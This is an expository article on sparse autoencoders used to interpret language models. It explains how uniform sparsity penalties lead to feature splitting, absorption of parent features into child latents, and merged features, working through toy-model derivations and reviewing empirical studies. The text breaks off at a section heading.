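# Per-sample sparsity penalties and hierarchical features in sparse autoencoders

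## Sparse autoencoders, sparsity penalties and concept hierarchies

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept that a person can recognise. Training applies a sparsity penalty for every direction used, which keeps the sums short enough to read but does not depend on how the directions' meanings relate. Concepts are often nested. For example, every elephant is an animal and every comma is a punctuation mark. Since 2024, researchers have argued that the sparsity penalty distorts the learned list where concepts are nested, but they disagree about how much of the distortion it explains and how to remove it.

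### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, a vector $x$ with $n$ entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

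One explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with single neurons. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it formally, each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the activation is a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The network may need a complicated computation to work out whether a feature is present. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear. What counts as a feature is less settled: Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and committed to none of them firmly. For present purposes a feature is a concept, such as "this text is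 in French", that researchers assume the model represents as a direction.

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is present. Rare features are seldom present together, so they interfere little. One of their toy networks had five features and two dimensions. When all the features were common, it represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented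 all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

If superposition occurs in language models, the features are there but nobody knows their directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that researchers therefore have to estimate features from activations or weights. By itself, this problem has no unique answer, because many combinations of, say, ten thousand directions add up to the same vector of 512 numbers. The method relies on sparsity because assuming that only a few features are present at once makes the problem tractable.

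### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each unit is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the active units:

$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $z$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$. Each entry belongs to one unit, or latent. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$ (row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which the encoder compares with the input, and a decoder direction $d_i$ (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero; in the simplest case it is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. Written out, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i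 d_i$, which has the same form as the sum of features above, apart from the constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z(x))$$

on average over a large sample of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ measures how far $z$ is from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Some versions add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

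Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues list two much larger, later dictionaries, one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and another with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fire.

These widths are not counts of the model's features. The loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, and has no term for the model's features or for a direction's effect on the model's output. Many papers nonetheless call the units "features", including the one by Bricken and colleagues. Shi and colleagues call them "latents" instead, because the method has to establish that the units are the model's features. They also cite a caution from the release of Gemma Scope, a public suite of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, that finding 30 million latents would not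 show that a model has 30 million features.

A latent's two directions can differ as well. In a comment printed with Bricken and colleagues' paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between encoder and decoder directions in an autoencoder that he trained himself. His explanation is that the encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder has to represent the feature itself. A small calculation bears him out. Suppose two features have unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ with cosine $c$. An encoder direction that responds to the first feature and ignores the second is

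$$e_1 = \frac{w_1 - c\,w_2}{1 - c^2},$$

since $e_1 \cdot w_1 = 1$ and $e_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$. The right decoder direction is still plain $w_1$, and the cosine between the two is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is below 1 whenever the features overlap. The inputs on which a latent fires and the direction that it then adds are thus separate matters. A latent could fire only on the word "comma" and add a direction that contains a good deal more than commas, and the loss would register nothing except the quality of the total and the number or size of the activations.

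### Ways of imposing sparsity

The oldest sparsity penalty in this line of work is the l1 penalty, the sum of the activation sizes, $S(z) = \sum_i z_i$. It has a usable slope everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. But because the penalty grows with the size of an activation, training pushes activations below their correct values. For one latent with a unit decoder direction and a correct value $a$, minimising $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. An autoencoder could also halve the penalty without changing its output by halving its encoder weights and doubling its decoder weights. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction to unit length.

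What researchers care about is usually the number of active latents, L0, for which l1 is a stand-in. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise L0 directly. Their JumpReLU function gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$, sets the activation to zero below the threshold and leaves it untouched above, so that large activations no longer shrink. The penalty becomes

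$$\lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 = \lambda \sum_i H(\pi_i - \theta_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before thresholding and the step function $H$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. A step has no slope to descend, but the *average* loss over many inputs does, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate it from inputs that fall close to the threshold. Their formula is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i),$$

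where $p_i$ is the density of $\pi_i$ and $I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ measures how much the reconstruction gains from latent $i$ when it is only just active. The threshold comes to rest where this average gain equals $\lambda$. So $\lambda$ acts as a price in units of squared error, and every latent faces the same one.

TopK autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit. On each input, the encoder keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and has no $\lambda$ to tune. However, a token that carries almost no information gets the same $K$ latents as a dense technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this limit by applying it to a whole batch. For a batch of $B$ inputs, the encoder keeps the $B \times K$ largest activations, so some inputs can use more latents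 than others. The trained autoencoder used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others, and the marker that opens each text was among the inputs that used the fewest. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

These rules all count each active latent separately. An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, and an l1 penalty adds $\lambda z_i$, regardless of which other latents are active. Under TopK, each active latent takes up one of $K$ places. None of the rules has a term for a *pair* of latents, so none can count a latent for less when its concept follows from that of another active latent.

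BatchTopK, like TopK, counts every active latent equally, so a latent for "animal" counts as one on any given input, whether or not a latent for "elephant" is also active. But BatchTopK sets one limit for the whole batch, which lets a complex input use more latents than a simple one. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to a separate penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier) for each input, and BatchTopK to one common weight for the batch.

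A uniform sparsity penalty of this kind does little harm when features occur independently, though real concepts rarely do. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with four latents and an l1 penalty on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features that occurred independently. The autoencoder recovered each feature perfectly in both the encoder and the decoder.

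### Hierarchies and feature splitting

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy by implication. A parent feature is present whenever its child is, so $P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child}) = 1$, while $P(\text{child} \mid \text{parent}) < 1$. For example, "elephant" implies "animal", and "comma" implies "punctuation mark". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives the example of "corgi", since an activation that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". Hierarchies can also involve spelling rather than natural kinds. The word "short" implies "starts with S", and this pair has become the standard example in the literature because spelling is easy to check.

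We can also think of each concept as the set of inputs on which it is present, so that a child is a subset of its parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives the example of "mammal" and "animal". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) requires that "tennis" be active on every input where "tennis racket" is, but allows "tennis" to occur alone, either because the text concerns tennis in general or some part of the game for which the dictionary has no latent. Co-occurrence is a weaker relation. "Red" and "triangle" may often appear together, but neither is the parent because each also appears without the other. The definition does not depend on whether language models arrange parents and children in any special geometry.

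Comparing dictionaries of different widths gave the first sign that hierarchies matter to autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a general latent in a small dictionary tends to split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One fired mainly on letters within base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on those that encode ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. The researchers also saw latents merge from one width to the next, so the pattern was more complex than a tree.

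Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L", and note that such a pair may work as well as a single latent for the letter, depending on the purpose. Splitting can also remove a general concept's latent from the dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that when "punctuation mark" splits into latents for full stops, question marks and commas, no latent for punctuation in general remains, although the model may well use that concept. The direction for punctuation is then present only as a component of each narrower latent's decoder direction.

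Researchers interpret splitting in different ways. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of fine-grained features, which a small dictionary summarises. As evidence, they showed that narrower latents are associated with different predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent that split from it, for "the" in machine-learning text, raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". But splitting can also occur without finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with exactly two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights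 up to about 7. Real activations are not round clouds, so this result does not show that any particular split in a language model is spurious. But a split alone is weak evidence of finer structure in the model, because the objective can favour splitting even when no such structure exists. Makelov and colleagues also found a two-valued property in GPT-2 small spread over at least ten latents with no discernible meaning of their own, and Shi and colleagues know of no study showing that those latents play distinct causal roles.

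In full splitting, the general latent disappears. Chanin and colleagues drew attention to feature absorption, a less visible outcome in which the general latent remains but does not activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Both outcomes are related to how the sparsity penalty treats nested concepts. An input that mentions an elephant also contains the concept "animal", so a dictionary with one latent for each concept has to activate both. A fixed penalty per active latent counts both every time, even though "elephant" already implies "animal".

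## The case that the sparsity penalty suppresses parent features

A sparsity penalty favors turning off a parent's latent on every input where a child's latent can add the parent's direction along with the child's. Chanin and colleagues proved this for one parent and one child. They showed that, among a range of autoencoders that all reconstruct the input perfectly, the l1 penalty is lowest for the one whose parent latent never fires when the child is present.

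### One parent and one child

Let $w_1$ be the direction of the parent feature ("starts with S") and $w_2$ that of the child ("short"). The proof assumes that both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, that a feature always has strength 1 when it is present, and that the autoencoder has no bias terms. All other features are perpendicular to these two and have their own latents, so they do not affect the calculation. The child never occurs without the parent. The parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, giving the activation $w_1$, and both occur together with probability $p_{11}$, giving $w_1 + w_2$. Otherwise neither occurs and the activation is zero.

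Chanin and colleagues give the two latents weights that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \qquad\quad e_2 = w_2, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1 .$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent detects one feature and adds that same feature. As $\delta$ rises to 1, where absorption is complete, the parent's latent responds less strongly when the child is present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent contains more of the parent.

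When the parent occurs alone, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the output is $w_1$, as it should be. When both features occur,

$$z_1 = (w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot(w_1 + w_2) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = w_2 \cdot (w_1 + w_2) = 1,$$

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2 .$$

The terms in $\delta$ cancel, because the child's latent adds exactly the part of $w_1$ that the parent's latent no longer adds. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and only the penalty can distinguish between them. The activations sum to 1 when the parent is alone and to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present, so the average l1 cost is

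$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta).$$

Its slope in $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$. As long as the child sometimes occurs, more absorption lowers the loss, and the minimum is at $\delta = 1$.

In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The l1 term is $0.20 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$ without absorption and $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$ with full absorption. Their autoencoder with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly, but the one they trained on these data, with the same number of latents and the same l1 penalty, learned the absorbed solution. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction but fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent added the sum of both directions. The latents for the other two features, which were still independent, were as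 clean as in the first autoencoder.

The encoder direction $w_1 - \delta w_2$ subtracts $\delta w_2$ only to turn the parent's latent off. In superposition, an encoder needs a similar subtraction to correct for interference between overlapping features, but here the two directions are perpendicular and don't interfere.

Absorption runs from parent to child because every input that contains the child also contains the parent. A latent for "short" can correctly add "starts with S" every time it fires, but a latent for "starts with S" that also added "short" would be wrong on every other word that begins with S. In the toy data, the parent's latent still fires on $0.20/0.25 = 80\%$ of the inputs that contain the parent. Each additional child with its own latent can reduce that share further. If these children together cover every occurrence of the parent, the parent's latent never fires, and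 absorption has become full splitting.

An L0 penalty is also lowest at $\delta = 1$, but it does not fall gradually as $\delta$ rises from zero. The number of active latents on a joint input stays at 2 for every $\delta$ below 1 and drops to 1 only at $\delta = 1$. If the autoencoder may accept some error, the drop comes a little earlier. The parent's latent reduces the squared error on a joint input by $(1-\delta)^2$, which is less than the $\lambda$ it adds to the penalty once $\delta$ exceeds $1 - \sqrt{\lambda}$. The argument from the slope therefore applies to l1 but not to L0. Absorption still occurs in practice under an L0 penalty, as Chanin and colleagues found in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use JumpReLU.

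### Decoder directions of fixed length

The published proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions, and $d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$ has length $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which grows from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Some of the saving therefore comes from longer decoder directions, which allow smaller activations. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding decoder directions to unit length.

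The calculation is easy to repeat with the loophole closed. Dividing $d_2$ by its length means that the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1 to produce the same output. The cost on a joint input becomes

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ at $\delta = 1$. The slope, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is negative throughout, so full absorption is still the cheapest point. In the toy data the average cost now falls from 0.30 to about 0.271, a saving of 0.029 where the published version gives 0.05. The incentive shrinks by about two fifths but survives.

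Unit-length decoder directions also allow a stronger conclusion than the original proof, which compares only autoencoders of one particular form. If activations are also never negative, the triangle inequality implies that their sum is at least the length of the vector they produce. The vector $w_1 + w_2$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, and $w_1$ has length 1. The absorbed code reaches both lower limits, so for one parent and one child, no autoencoder that reconstructs these inputs perfectly can have a lower l1 penalty.

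### Limits on the number of active latents

TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty, and absorption leaves room under that limit for other latents. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on a larger toy model with twelve perpendicular features. Ten occur independently with probability 0.15 each. The parent occurs with probability 0.4, and the child accompanies it 60% of the time, so the child's overall probability is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. They again found a clear absorption pattern between the parent's latent and the child's.

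A count of the active latents explains the result. A dictionary with one latent per feature needs, on average,

$$10 \times 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$$

active latents per input. With absorption, an input that contains both parent and child needs one latent for the pair, so the average is $1.5 + 0.4 = 1.90$. The text of the paper gives the limit as $K = 2$, which lies between the two. The absorbed code fits within the limit and can reconstruct everything. The code with one latent per feature is over the limit by 0.14 latents per input, and since each omitted latent leaves out a perpendicular vector of length 1, its average squared error is 0.14. (The caption of the corresponding figure gives $K = 12$. That is presumably a slip, since twelve active latents for twelve features would be no limit at all.)

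Suppose instead that $K$ were 3. Both codes would then fit within the limit and reconstruct perfectly, so the BatchTopK objective would assign them the same loss. It would no longer favour absorption over the correct features, or the reverse, and the result would depend on where training started and how it proceeded. A high limit may also cause other problems, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders mix correlated features when L0 is too high as well as when it is too low.

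Ordinary TopK limits each input separately, so the average number of features present does not determine whether absorption reduces error. With $K = 2$, an input that contains the parent, the child and at least one other feature exceeds the limit. At least one of the ten independent features is present on $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%$ of inputs, so absorption would reduce squared error by one unit on about four fifths of the inputs that contain the child. With $K = 3$, it would do so on about 46% of them, because at least two other features would have to be present. The incentive for absorption weakens gradually as $K$ rises, whereas under BatchTopK it disappears once the limit passes 2.14.

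Nobody knows the corresponding count for a language model. But autoencoders trained on language models leave some reconstruction error, and as long as they do, activating another latent in a freed place can reduce it. A limit on the number of active latents is therefore likely to encourage absorption in practice, even without an explicit penalty on each latent.

### Varying strengths, loose nesting and sibling features

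The proof assumes that features always have the same strength and that the child never occurs without the parent. Real features presumably satisfy neither condition exactly. Chanin and colleagues relaxed each assumption in turn and both times found what they call partial absorption, in which the child's latent takes over some of the parent's direction and the parent's latent still fires on joint inputs, but more weakly. An earlier blog post from the same group, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, describes the same experiments. The table shows how the trained latents responded to sample inputs.

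| Toy data | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first experiment, the parent's strength varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (the published appendix calls 0.1 the variance). This puts full absorption at a disadvantage, because a single latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio and cannot follow changes in the parent's strength. The parent's latent makes up the difference. The figures agree well with the unit-length version of the proof, in which the child's latent fires at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so an activation of 1.27 corresponds to $\delta \approx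 0.78$. The child's latent then adds 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent's latent adds the remaining 0.22, for a total of 1.00. When the parent's strength drops to 0.90, the parent's latent drops to 0.12. At 0.75, the child's latent already adds slightly too much, and the parent's latent switches off because it cannot go negative to subtract the excess.

Under partial absorption, the parent's latent usually still fires when the parent is present, so it is a better detector than under full absorption. But its activation no longer measures how strongly the parent is present, and a threshold that removes weak activations would make it miss some of these cases, as it does under full absorption.

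In the second experiment, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. A child's latent that also adds the parent's direction is wrong on the inputs where the child is alone. The activation of 1.05 corresponds to $\delta \approx 0.3$, so on those inputs the autoencoder adds about 0.3 of a parent that is absent. This error remains after training because it is small. For low values of $\delta$, the l1 penalty falls in proportion to $\delta$ while the squared error grows with $\delta^2$, so a little absorption lowers the total loss even when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. The best $\delta$ also rises with the penalty weight. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* confirms this. When the l1 coefficient rose from 0.005 to 0.02, the parent's latent stopped firing altogether on joint inputs, although the child still occurred alone as often as before.

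Absorption is free of error only if a parent's children never occur together, a third assumption that is easy to miss because the proof has only one child. Suppose a parent has two children, each with a latent that has fully absorbed it. If both children are present, each latent adds the parent's direction, so the reconstruction contains the parent twice. Smaller activations can partly compensate, but if the parent and both children have strength 1, the error is smallest when each latent fires at 2/3, which still leaves a squared error of 1/3. Spelling meets the assumption, since a token that is "short" cannot also be "snake". In a hierarchy of topics, where a passage can concern both algebra and geometry, absorption should reduce the loss by less, and a result about first letters may apply less strongly.

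### Sharing weights between encoder and decoder

In the proof, absorption depends on the parent's latent having an encoder direction, $w_1 - \delta w_2$, that differs from its decoder direction, $w_1$. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore tries an older design, the tied autoencoder, in which each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. With $w_1$ as its only direction, the parent's latent receives $w_1 \cdot (w_1 + w_2) = 1$ on a joint input, the same as when the parent is alone, so the encoder cannot turn the latent off when the child is present.

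In the toy model with four features, tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption completely, and the autoencoder recovered the true directions. In a harder toy model, ten features shared nine dimensions, so each had a cosine similarity of about ±0.1 with the others. An untied autoencoder showed absorption there too, but a tied one recovered all ten features. The tied autoencoder no longer reconstructed its input perfectly, however, because without a separate encoder direction it could not ignore overlapping features. One commenter on the post adds that tied autoencoders are much less sparse on real activations. The reply is that some of the lost sparsity may have come from absorption, so losing that part would not matter.

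The same group then trained tied JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and still found absorption or something similar. *Broken Latents*, their second post, reports this result and uses more toy models to investigate the cause. A tied autoencoder recovered a parent and its two children when it had at least as many latents as features, but failed when it had fewer. In one toy model, the autoencoder had five latents for twenty perpendicular features. One of the weaker features was the parent of two stronger ones and had no latent of its own. The two children's latents each contained part of the parent and a negative part of the other child. The negative part reduces the double counting when both children are present.

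This failure arises because a latent that includes some of an unrepresented parent lowers the reconstruction error, which matters for autoencoders with fewer latents than features to represent. The mechanism in the proof cannot be the cause, because the parent has no latent to suppress, and *Broken Latents* hesitates to call the failure absorption. The tied experiments therefore support the explanation of absorption in the setting where Chanin and colleagues stated it, but leave open how much of what goes wrong in a language model it explains.

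### Merging independent features

A penalty on each active latent can also distort features that are not nested. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Demian Till, 2024), which predates the work on absorption, argues that the l1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features. For a red triangle, the l1 penalty is 2 if "red" and "triangle" have separate latents, but $\sqrt{2}$ if a single latent has a unit direction halfway between the two. An L0 penalty falls from two active latents to one. This is the same reduction as for "short" and "starts with S", although neither "red" nor "triangle" implies the other.

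By the triangle inequality, the code with the lowest sparsity penalty for any input is a single latent that points straight at it. The penalty alone therefore favours a separate latent for every distinct combination of features, and only the width of the dictionary limits this. Five colours and three shapes, for example, are eight features but fifteen combinations. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model with independent features, the autoencoder had four latents for four features, so it could not merge any two without losing the ability to represent them separately. *Broken Latents* reports that an untied autoencoder with eight latents, trained on four independent features that each occurred 20% of the time, learned an additional latent for the combination of two of them. When both were present, only the combined latent fired.

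Unlike independent features, nested features can be merged without a spare latent. The child's existing latent can add the parent's direction to its own without losing anything, because the child never appears without the parent. This is why absorption occurred even in a dictionary of exactly the right size, where independent features remained separate.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested composition directly, using data with two groups of two features each, like two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each group. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, placing one group's features at opposite ends of one axis and the other group's at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The autoencoders trained on the result mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to pairs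 such as "red triangle". When the two features in an input always had equal strength, only one of five autoencoders found any of the four original features. When the strengths varied independently, almost all of the autoencoders learned the pairs, and learned them more cleanly.

Readers objected that this might not be a failure. If features only ever occur in pairs, nothing in the data identifies the single features as the true ones, and the data vary mainly along the diagonals. One of the post's writers agreed about the equal-strength data, replying that its real features were not the ones the post had claimed.

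A further experiment is less open to this objection. Here 75% of the inputs contained one feature alone, so the data did identify the single features. The autoencoders found them more often, but still not reliably. It would be natural to blame the penalty for this as well, yet a short calculation suggests otherwise. Strengths were uniform between 0 and 1. A lone feature has an average l1 cost of 0.50 if it has its own latent, and of 0.71 if two diagonal latents have to combine to produce it. A pair costs 1.00 on average with separate latents and 0.94 with diagonal ones. With 75% lone features, the averages are

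$$0.75 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 1.00 \approx 0.63 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.75 \times 0.71 + 0.25 \times 0.94 \approx 0.77 .$$

The penalty therefore favours the single features in this experiment, and an autoencoder that learns diagonals has failed to find the better solution. Till noted in a comment on the post that many autoencoders also failed to find the optimal solution for the first data set, which was the diagonals. He suspected that training gets stuck in poor solutions when there are so few dimensions. The flat penalty can explain the composed features in the data where features never occur alone, because the diagonals incur a lower penalty there (0.94 against 1.00), but it cannot explain every composed latent that the autoencoders learned.

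### Dropping the children

If the penalty on each active latent is high enough, keeping the parent and dropping the children can lower the total loss. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive the penalty at which this happens in their preprint *HiPACE*. They call the outcome "absorption", a term Chanin and colleagues use for the reverse. In *HiPACE*, the family collapses into a shared parent direction and the details of the children are lost.

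Their model has a parent direction $v$ of length 1 and several children with directions $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $r_i$ have length 1, are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and carry what is specific to each child. The number $\alpha$ sets how much a child differs from the parent. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions,

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \text{ present}} r_i .$$

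With an L0 penalty, Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of encoding this input. One latent per child reconstructs it exactly and costs $\lambda k$. A single latent for the parent, active at strength $k$, costs only $\lambda$, but it loses all the parts specific to the children, for a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, that is, when

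$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

With three children and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$. At a penalty of 0.5 per active latent, the three child latents have a loss of 1.5, which is lower than the parent latent's $1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0$, where the 1.5 is reconstruction error. At a penalty of 1, the children's loss rises to 3.0 and the parent's to 2.5, so the parent's is lower. The threshold would be 1.0 with two children, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of children grows. With a single child there is no threshold, because both codes use one latent and the child's has no error.

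Each direction $u_i$ already contains the parent, as does the decoder direction of an absorbed child latent, so what Zhang and colleagues call child coding is absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense. A dictionary with separate latents for the parent and children would have one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$, and would need $k + 1$ active latents to reconstruct the input exactly. Its sparsity penalty would be $\lambda(k+1)$, which is always more than the $\lambda k$ for child coding. Zhang and colleagues also consider codes that use the parent's latent and only some of the specific parts, and find that for any given $\lambda$, no such code has a lower loss than both child coding and the parent's latent alone. In this model, a low $\lambda$ therefore favours child latents that include the parent, and a high $\lambda$ favours a parent latent with the children missing, so no value of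 $\lambda$ favours separate latents for both.

Child coding works somewhat better in this model than in the one with a single parent of fixed strength. The parent's contribution grows with the number of children, so an input with two children contains the parent's direction twice, and the double counting described above does not arise. The parent also never occurs without a child, so the data do not require a latent for it. The derivation does not settle the empirical question of whether "fruit" is twice as strong in a sentence about apples and pears as in one about apples.

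On artificial data, Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the families and the value of $\alpha^2$ in 30 combinations and found the transition within about 5% of the predicted value in each. That check compares the losses of the two codes on sampled inputs, so it mainly confirms the algebra and the averaging over different numbers of children. In a harder test, using trained TopK autoencoders, the switch occurred within one step of the predicted limit in 12 of 16 combinations. The four exceptions all had families of sixteen children, and their trained dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the specific parts.

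The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small open model, with publicly released TopK autoencoders, and took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. In their preregistered main test, they estimated the threshold for each of 50 families and measured how often the family's members, presented one at a time, shared the same most active latent. Families with a higher threshold should share less, and the test required a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower. The correlation was $+0.41$, opposite to the predicted direction. A replication that included the larger Pythia-410m also failed.

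Zhang and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to family size. In a small family, one latent ranks first for a larger share of the members by chance alone, and the correlation was close to zero after they subtracted this baseline. A more basic problem is that the test does not match the theory, because each input contained only one member of the family and the formula has no threshold when only one child is present. The estimate used family size in place of the number of children present, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modelling choice, not a direct application of the theorem.

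After this failure, they developed a different measure on the same 50 families. It compares how closely the autoencoder's decoder directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the directions of the family's individual members. Controlling for family size, they found that this measure's correlation with the estimated threshold was $-0.68$ at layer 6 and $-0.93$ at layer 11. They then froze the procedure, applied it to new families, and obtained $-0.61$ (75 families) and $-0.91$ (41 families). Random groups of words did not reproduce these values.

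Since Zhang and colleagues fixed the procedure before they scored the new families, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the first 50. But its connection to the theory is loose. They chose the measure after the registered one had failed, and they defined the shared direction differently at the two layers. The layer-6 definition did no better than random groups at layer 11. With family size held constant, the estimated threshold varies only with $\alpha^2$, the spread of a family's members around their shared direction. A tight cluster of words could well produce a prominent shared decoder direction for reasons unrelated to a penalty on using latents, and these autoencoders were trained with a fixed limit instead of such a penalty.

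Zhang and colleagues also added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured the effect on its preference for the parent category's name. The parent direction raised the score by 0.0523, as did the child directions, and random directions had almost no effect. The family directions therefore affect the model's output, but the experiment cannot distinguish a parent from its children, which is the distinction the threshold concerns.

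## How often parent features go missing in language models

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption in language models in 2024. They measured it using first letters, which are easy to check and which Gemma-2-2B can name reliably. Later studies confirm that absorption is common in wide, very sparse autoencoders, but they also describe autoencoders with almost none. One of these studies disputes that the latents that take over the parent's direction are its children.

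### The word "short"

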